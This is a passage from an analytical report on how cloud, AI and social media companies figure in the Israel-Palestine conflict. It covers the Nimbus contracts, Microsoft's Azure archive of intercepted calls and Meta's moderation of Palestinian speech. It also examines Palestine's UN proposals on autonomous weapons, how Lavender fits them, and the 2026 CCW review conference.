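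Another clause covers cases where a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company must then send Israel a payment in shekels based on the country's dialling code, such as 1,000 for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). If even that would reveal too much, it pays 100,000. The officials noted that the demand "might collide" with American law. Amazon said it has no processes for circumventing confidentiality obligations, Google called any suggestion that it evades the law "categorically wrong", and the Finance Ministry said it does not compel companies to break the law. Neither Amazon nor Google would say whether it had ever sent such a payment.

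Several Israeli security sources told reporters that the army uses Nimbus infrastructure extensively. The Intercept reported, in an article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Israel's leading arms makers must also buy from Nimbus. The published documents leave Israel free to use Google's and Amazon's services for targeting, but they contain no example of this. Amazon says it cannot see what its customers run. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that companies must still look for harm. In Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*, he cites the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard under which companies should reassess their risks when circumstances change, as they did in October 2023.

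### Microsoft, OpenAI and the growth in military use

Microsoft bid for Nimbus and lost, but it kept separate contracts with Israel's Defense Ministry. In January 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian reported, based on commercial records, that dozens of military units had bought Azure services. They included Ofek, the air force unit that manages the "target bank", large databases of potential targets for airstrikes. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the ministry also paid $10 million for 19,000 hours of help from Microsoft's engineers.

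Translation made up about half of the AI services the ministry bought in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 accounted for about a quarter. By March 2024, monthly consumption of AI services was 64 times its level in the month before the war. The records do not show how any unit used the services. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which makes intelligence or combat use more likely but does not prove it.

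*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), published by the Associated Press in February 2025, quotes an Israeli intelligence officer who worked with the systems. He said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance, and that analysts could then check the results against Israel's own targeting systems. Azure could also identify people giving each other directions, and the military's AI could use those directions to pinpoint locations. This is the clearest public account of how a commercial product fed into targeting. In it, Azure prepares the material that analysts compare with the output of Habsora or Lavender.

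The same investigation found that use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the October attack. +972 Magazine gave a 64-fold rise for the same month, so the reporters probably measured different things or chose different baselines. Both multiples give little indication of the absolute amount, because the army had only started buying GPT-4 in August 2023 and so began from a low base. The storage figures are easier to interpret. The military's data on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024.

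One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, though he did not identify the software. The IDF says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. It also says that AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they have often reduced civilian casualties.

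OpenAI said it has no partnership with the Israeli military. It had refused Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model before the unit trained its own. The army could still buy GPT-4 through Azure. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its terms, and it now allows national security uses that fit its mission.

Microsoft responded to the reports in May 2025. After an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm it did not name, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI "to target or harm people in the conflict in Gaza". It also said it had given the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others. But Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's Ministry of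 Defense does on clouds run by other companies. The investigators interviewed dozens of Microsoft employees and read documents, but these sources were unlikely to show how an analyst chose a target.

### The archive of intercepted calls

On 6 August 2025 the three outlets undermined the review by reporting that Unit 8200 had been keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. The project took shape after Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. A separate, customised area of Azure let it store the calls of millions,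 and the unit aimed to store "a million calls an hour".

By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were phone calls, that would be roughly 36 hours for each of the territory's 5.5 million or so Palestinians. But the documents do not separate Unit 8200's data from that of other units, so the real number of hours per person is lower by an unknown amount.

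Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza and had often used it as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had served there said that when the army wants to arrest someone without a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Other sources said it had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. This testimony is stronger evidence about targeting than the sales records, which show only a purchase, because it describes how the archive was used. But the sources are anonymous, and they did not identify a strike that depended on a particular call.

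Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had not known of any surveillance of civilians. After publication, the IDF denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. This denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it sells cloud services to the Defense Ministry.

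Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate again. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He credited the reporters with information that Microsoft could not obtain itself because it does not read its customers' data. He based the decision on the company's ban on mass surveillance of civilians and did not mention airstrikes.

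Unit 8200 probably kept its archive after Microsoft's withdrawal. According to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Amazon did not comment. Under the leaked Nimbus terms, Amazon could not withdraw service as Microsoft had.

### Microsoft after the withdrawal

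The affair continued through 2026. The Institute for Human Rights and Business reports in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that Microsoft Israel's general manager, Alon Haimovich, left along with other senior staff, and that Microsoft placed the subsidiary under its French management. On 7 May 2026, the American digital rights group EFF joined Amnesty International, 7amleh and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings in full.

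Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June with a short public report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It leaves the September findings unchanged and promises stricter reviews before national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and new ways for staff to raise concerns. It also confirms that neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files. The inquiry therefore could not establish whether officers had used the calls to plan strikes. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, cloud services and AI translation. Investors have applied less pressure than activists. In December 2025, shareholders voted down a proposal that would have made the company assess how well its human rights checks work, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*.

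On 7 December 2026 two campaign groups, The Rights Forum and Eko, asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft over Al Munasseq, an app Palestinians must use to apply for Israeli permits to work, seek medical care, pray or visit family. The Bosnian broadcaster Federalna reports in *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026) that the complaint relies on a whistleblower's technical records, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed. The groups say that Microsoft's Dutch servers process core functions of the app, and that permit holders must send a selfie with their location to confirm they have returned to the West Bank. They also say the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, which they describe as a risk rather than a proven use. Microsoft said it takes the allegations seriously and will answer any questions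 from regulators.

A coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft its second warning in a year on the eve of the company's annual meeting. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services Likely Contributing Substantially* (2026), the groups believe there is a credible basis to conclude that Microsoft's contracts contribute to genocide and war crimes. They want an independent investigation of every contract with the Israeli government that may contribute to violations.

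### Francesca Albanese's argument about complicity

These warnings follow reasoning that Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territory, set out in mid-2025 in *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, a report to the Human Rights Council. Special rapporteurs are independent experts whose conclusions do not bind the UN or its members. Albanese starts from the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2024 that Israel's presence in the territory is unlawful. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company is responsible for harm it causes or contributes to, and it must also act on harm directly linked to its products. Albanese argues that abuses are so integral to the occupation that no company can deal with the occupation without being connected to them. In her view, ordinary due diligence is therefore not enough and companies should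 withdraw. She also argues that executives who continue despite the court's warnings may be criminally liable.

Among technology firms, Albanese names Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for Nimbus, and Microsoft for its cloud and AI services. She also names IBM for running the central database of Israel's population and immigration authority, which holds biometric data on Palestinians, and Hewlett Packard companies for supplying the military administration, prisons and police. She finds reasonable grounds to believe that the American data company Palantir provided predictive policing software and a platform that combines battlefield data for automated decisions.

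Israel's mission in Geneva called the report legally groundless, defamatory and an abuse of office. Palantir has denied involvement in Lavender or Habsora, but says it is proud to support Israeli defence in other ways. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told employees in an internal forum that applying the word genocide to Gaza was offensive, and called the UN "transparently antisemitic".

The step from corporate responsibility to criminal guilt is the weakest part of the argument. Several international tribunals have convicted people for knowingly giving substantial help to a crime, but the statute of the International Criminal Court requires an accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating it. A company that rents out general-purpose storage can plausibly deny such a purpose. Since September 2025, it has been harder for Microsoft to deny knowing about mass surveillance. It is also harder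 for Google and Amazon to claim ignorance if they signed contracts giving up their power to intervene.

The UN human rights office uses a narrower method, keeping a database of businesses involved in listed activities, including surveillance, in Israeli settlements. According to GCHRAGD's *Human Rights Situation in Palestine and Other Occupied Arab Territories* (2025), a Geneva human rights centre's record of the Human Rights Council's debate that September, the office had assessed 215 companies and listed 158, and had yet to assess another 381. It had started with firms that have a physical link to the land, such as builders and quarries, so its list contains little information about cloud suppliers.

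The United States imposed sanctions on Albanese on 9 July 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused her of "political and economic warfare" and objected to her letters warning American companies and her calls for the International Criminal Court to investigate their executives. At the September debate, which Israel did not attend, the State of Palestine condemned the sanctions as unlawful and endorsed the report.

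### How Meta moderated Palestinian speech

Technology companies also affect what Palestinians can say in public. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to review its conduct during the May 2021 fighting. BSR's review, published in September 2022, found that Meta had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and it more often left up Hebrew posts that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier, a program that scores posts for likely violations, for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A contractor also put the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of the Jerusalem mosque, on a block list because an armed group under US sanctions had a similar name. BSR found unintentional bias in the results but no intentional bias. Meta agreed to carry out 10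 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta normally hid comments when a classifier was 80 per cent certain they were hostile, but lowered the threshold to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories after 7 October 2023. If such scores are accurate, three in four comments right at the new threshold would not be hostile. Officers who lowered Lavender's threshold faced the same trade-off, with far worse consequences for the people wrongly selected.

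In *Meta's Broken Promises* (December 2023), Human Rights Watch examined 1,050 cases in which Facebook or Instagram had removed or suppressed content in October and November 2023. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal function did not work. Human Rights Watch blamed heavy reliance on automation, vague rules on "dangerous organizations" and government requests to remove posts. The cases came from more than 60 countries, but the researchers had asked the public to submit them, so they can show recurring types of error but not how often Meta makes them or whether it treats Israeli users better. Human Rights Watch warned that the sample does not reflect the overall pattern. Meta replied that a thousand examples out of an enormous number of posts do not prove systemic censorship. It admitted making mistakes but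 denied deliberately suppressing a particular voice.

7amleh's *Erased and Suppressed* (2025) adds testimony from Palestinian journalists, influencers and media outlets about deleted posts, suspended accounts and shrinking audiences. It has the same limitation, since the group sought out people with complaints. Unlike these studies, a BBC investigation of December 2024 included a comparison. It found that engagement with the Facebook pages of 20 Palestinian news outlets fell by 77 per cent in the year after the attack, while engagement with the pages of 20 Israeli outlets rose by 37 per cent. Power cuts and the deaths of journalists could explain some of the fall, though one would expect a war to increase interest in local news. Meta said it had publicly announced temporary measures in October 2023, and denied deliberately suppressing anyone.

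### Generated images and influence operations

In May 2024, after an Israeli strike killed dozens of displaced people in Rafah, in southern Gaza, Instagram users shared an AI-generated picture of long rows of tents, some of them spelling out "All eyes on Rafah", more than 47 million times within days. It was the most widely shared AI image of the war, and its creator did not try to disguise who was behind it. The Picture did not resemble any real camp. Some researchers suggested that it spread so far partly because it contained no blood or bodies for moderation software to detect.

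Two covert operations that used OpenAI's models to write about the Gaza war reached few people. In May 2024 OpenAI and Meta exposed a campaign by STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, which had used the models to write pro-Israel comments and articles. Its fake accounts posed as various people, including Jewish students and African Americans. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts. About 2,000 people followed the Instagram accounts. The New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the campaign, but the ministry denied this. In August 2024 OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that wrote about Gaza and the US election while posing as both progressives and conservatives. Most of its social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments.

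## The State of Palestine's positions at the UN and its own AI plans

The State of Palestine called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in a 2022 statement at the UN. In March 2023, seven months before the Gaza war, it submitted a detailed proposal to the group of experts that discusses these weapons in Geneva. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Palestine is one of the treaty's 128 parties, so it takes part in the group as a full member. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

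### The 2023 proposal

State of Palestine (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without human intervention. Sensors capture data, software processes it, and the system selects a target that matches a stored profile, then applies force. The person who activates the weapon accepts that it will attack something but does not determine exactly when, where or what. The definition is broad enough to include a pressure-activated mine, but it excludes systems that only navigate, land or refuel by themselves.

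A government could escape such a definition by adding a button for someone to press. Palestine's answer is the idea of nominal human input, a human step that adds no information or judgement and so does not change what the machine does. The proposal calls such a step "mindless" and gives three examples:

- pressing a button that starts the processing of sensor data
- clicking to accept a selected target without considering what it is
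- triggering the use of force without verifying the target or the scale of the attack

If people contribute nothing more than this after activation, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

Palestine wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any system designed or used to target people directly. Such systems identify people by patterns such as a face, body temperature or gait. Palestine considers it dehumanising to reduce people to such data in order to attack them. It also argues that no pattern can show who is a lawful target, because that depends on what someone is doing at the time. A system might, for example, treat every man of military age as a fighter. Keeping civilians out of the area would not solve the problem, because medics and wounded soldiers, whom the law also protects, would remain.

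The second prohibition covers weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. A person has such control when they understand and influence an attack enough to judge whether it is lawful and be accountable for it. Palestine sets four tests for control, and a weapon must pass all of them.

| Test | What it requires | Some of the rules proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The user can reasonably anticipate how the weapon will behave | Limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes; no use in cities or towns |
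| Reliable | The weapon performs consistently, safely and securely | Protection against hacking; checks before each use |
| Understandable and explainable | The user knows what will trigger an attack and can explain afterwards why the weapon struck | Avoidance of machine learning; manuals and training |
| Traceable | Responsibility for a wrongful attack leads back to a person | Digital logs; audits |

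Under these rules, autonomous weapons could generally attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as radars, munitions and naval vessels. A house becomes a lawful target only through the way someone uses it, and that can change between the moment a soldier activates a weapon and the moment it strikes. Palestine wants the rules in a binding treaty and opposes agreeing on voluntary principles first, because it is concerned that each state would interpret such principles differently while the weapons spread.

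### Whether Lavender fits the definition

The second example of nominal input closely resembles a check that an Israeli intelligence officer described to +972 Magazine. He said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions and confirmed only that the target was a man.

Even this match is not exact. Under Palestine's test, an input is nominal only if the outcome would have been the same without it. The officer's check involved very little judgement, but it could change the outcome, because it would have removed a woman whom Lavender had listed by mistake.

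The bigger difficulty is that Lavender does not attack anyone. The officers said that after someone had approved a name, the army estimated civilian deaths largely with automatic and inaccurate tools, but people still chose the bomb and authorised the strike. An officer who goes ahead with a strike that he expects to kill more than 100 civilians, as happened when the army targeted one battalion commander, has made a decision, however unlawful it may be. Calling the result an autonomous weapon would require treating Lavender, the tracking software and the aircraft as a single system and showing that every human step between them was nominal. The testimony supports the claim that the approval of names was nominal, and to some extent the estimates of civilian deaths, but not the decision to strike.

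The idea is also hard to apply, because whether an input is nominal depends on the user as well as the machine. The same program would be part of an autonomous weapon when one officer clicks through its list without reading the files, and a decision-support system when a colleague reads them. Lawyers who review a weapon before an army adopts it can't know which will happen. Inspectors would need the logs, and probably some way to tell how carefully an officer had looked. If analysts independently verify every target, as the IDF says, Lavender falls outside the definition.

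Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, among autonomous weapons. The Harpy was built to destroy radars, which Palestine gives as an example of an acceptable target. Applied literally, Palestine's proposal might therefore permit the Harpy, subject to limits on time and place, while its prohibitions would not cover Lavender, another Israeli system.

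Palestine's reasons for the first prohibition fit Lavender much better than the prohibition's definition does. They include the reduction of people to data, the assumption that men of fighting age are fighters, and the bulk collection of personal information that such targeting encourages. But both prohibitions apply only to autonomous weapons. States could cover software like Lavender, which recommends targets, by extending the idea of nominal input to the whole chain of decisions behind an attack, or by writing separate rules for it.

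### What Palestine has said since the war began

By November 2024, Palestine had stopped making this distinction. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting, State of Palestine (2024) described Israel's conduct in Gaza and the West Bank as a real case of autonomous weapons use, and complained that states preferred to discuss such weapons in theory. It said its warnings that armies would test AI on people in the global South "fell on deaf ears" and that the world was now witnessing "an AI-powered genocide". Israel rejects the accusation of genocide and the claim that its software selects targets autonomously.

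The paper's analysis is weaker than that of the 2023 proposal. It names Habsora and Lavender as the primary reason for the large number of civilian deaths, but gives no evidence to separate the software's effect from that of the army's rules for attacks. It also lists remote-controlled quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, as autonomous weapons, attributing this to a UN expert on racism. A British surgeon who had worked in Gaza reported children's accounts of being shot by such drones after a bombing. If a soldier was steering the drone and firing, the act could be a grave crime, but the drone would not be autonomous under Palestine's own definition.

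In its 2024 paper, Palestine asked for more than a treaty. It called for an immediate moratorium on developing autonomous weapons designed to target people, an arms embargo on Israel, and an end to sales of surveillance technology to Israel, citing Amnesty International's report on facial recognition for the last demand. The embargo and the ban on surveillance sales would not depend on whether Lavender is a weapon, so in this respect the 2024 paper is broader than the 2023 proposal.

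Palestine was more careful in its 2025 statement to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Councillor Qais Kasabri warned that AI-assisted systems can speed up targeting, produce "expansive target lists" and make misidentification and disproportionate harm more likely. Palestine asked for strict safeguards on any military use of AI and, separately, for a treaty on autonomous weapons with the same two prohibitions as in 2023. Kasabri still counted autonomous weapons among the systems used in Gaza, but the request for safeguards covers Lavender whether or not it counts as an autonomous weapon.

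In 2026 the State of Palestine told the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international sale of weapons, that Israel's campaign was the most sustained and intense bombing of a populated area in history. It also accused Israel of continuing its attacks despite a "so-called ceasefire".

### Official reactions to the targeting reports

The report on Lavender appeared on 3 April 2024, and officials responded within days. John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, told CNN that the United States was looking into the report but had not verified it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said on 5 April that he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel used AI to identify targets, particularly in crowded residential areas. He said no part of a life-and-death decision should be left to an algorithm. Taken literally, his statement goes further than Palestine's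 2023 proposal, because it would rule out software that only recommends targets.

On the same day, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on the occupied Palestinian territory by 28 votes to 6, with 13 abstentions. Palestine's 2024 paper summarises it as condemning Israel's use of AI "in the commission of international crimes". The resolution is more cautious. It concerns the use of AI to aid military decisions that may contribute to such crimes, and does not find that AI had been used to commit one. The paper's next claim, that Habsora and Lavender caused most of the deaths, is Palestine's own. The United States voted against the resolution, and Israel's ambassador said that a vote for it was a vote for Hamas.

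Israel has also resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons. It has argued in Geneva that humanitarian law already governs them and that they may have military and humanitarian advantages, such as greater precision. According to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Israel joined the United States and Russia in November 2026 in opposing binding rules that around 100 countries supported.

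### The 2026 review conference

In 2023, the CCW's parties told their expert group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared that this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

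By the end of a session in March 2026, support had grown to more than 70 states. There, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The difference matters for Palestine's proposal, which includes four tests of whether a weapon allows its user to predict and explain an attack. A user could act carefully and in good faith with a weapon that fails all four.

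The draft also lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, both of which Palestine had wanted. Before the group's last session in August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged states to add both, and pointed out that earlier versions of the draft had contained the second. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to normal use before the weapon strikes. Palestine had described the same problem of changing circumstances in 2023.

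The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign group favours a treaty, but its figure is close to the one Reuters reported.

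*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Its publisher, Lex International, is an advocacy group that also wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main provisions were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", and overnight it became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a commitment to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone an hour and a half later.

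The parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that they have two years to do so and that the result could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could also see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

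The outcome is worse than a delay for Palestine because its proposal depends on two prohibitions, and the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions. A binding protocol remains possible, but Russia, the United States or Israel could block it at any stage.

Supporters of a treaty have other options. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties, at least 65, can convene a negotiating conference without consensus. States could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Israel joined neither treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated the same way could put political pressure on Israel and make it harder for Israeli companies to sell such weapons abroad, but it would not legally bind the IDF.

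### Separate talks on military AI

States discuss decision-support systems in a different and even less developed forum. They met with civil society groups in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first under UN auspices on military AI in general. The General Assembly had asked for an "informal exchange", not a negotiation.

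Human Rights Watch's briefing for the meeting treated Lavender and Habsora as tools that draw inferences from data and left autonomous weapons to a separate treaty. The organization called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to require predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, essentially the four tests that Palestine had proposed for autonomous weapons. They would also have to keep the pace of work within what users can mentally handle. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. That argument applies to a 20-second check whether or not Lavender counts as a weapon.

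The prospects for a moratorium are uncertain. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the talks as a possible step towards a permanent forum but notes that the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. The United States has its own reasons to be cautious about a moratorium, since it has described using AI to identify potential targets in its 2026 campaign against Iran.

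### AI plans at home

The Palestinian Authority also has civilian plans for AI, including a national AI strategy and an AI centre with Korean backing. Its Ministry of Telecommunications and Digital Economy is responsible for these plans but only partly controls how much of them turns into working services.

Under the interim agreement of 1995, Palestinian operators need Israel's consent to use radio frequencies. They could not launch 3G mobile internet in the West Bank until January 2018, more than a decade after Israeli companies did, and operators in Gaza still had only 2G when the war began. Israel also controls imports and restricts telecommunications equipment that it considers usable for military purposes. A Palestinian ministry that wanted its own data centre would need Israel's permission to bring in much of the hardware. Renting computing power abroad would avoid that problem, but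 the largest suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also serve the Israeli government.

The Palestinian Authority is also short of money. Israel collects import taxes on its behalf and has withheld large sums since October 2023, leaving the Authority unable to pay its employees in full. In Gaza, the war has destroyed much of the telephone and internet network, so basic connections have to be repaired before most uses of AI are possible.
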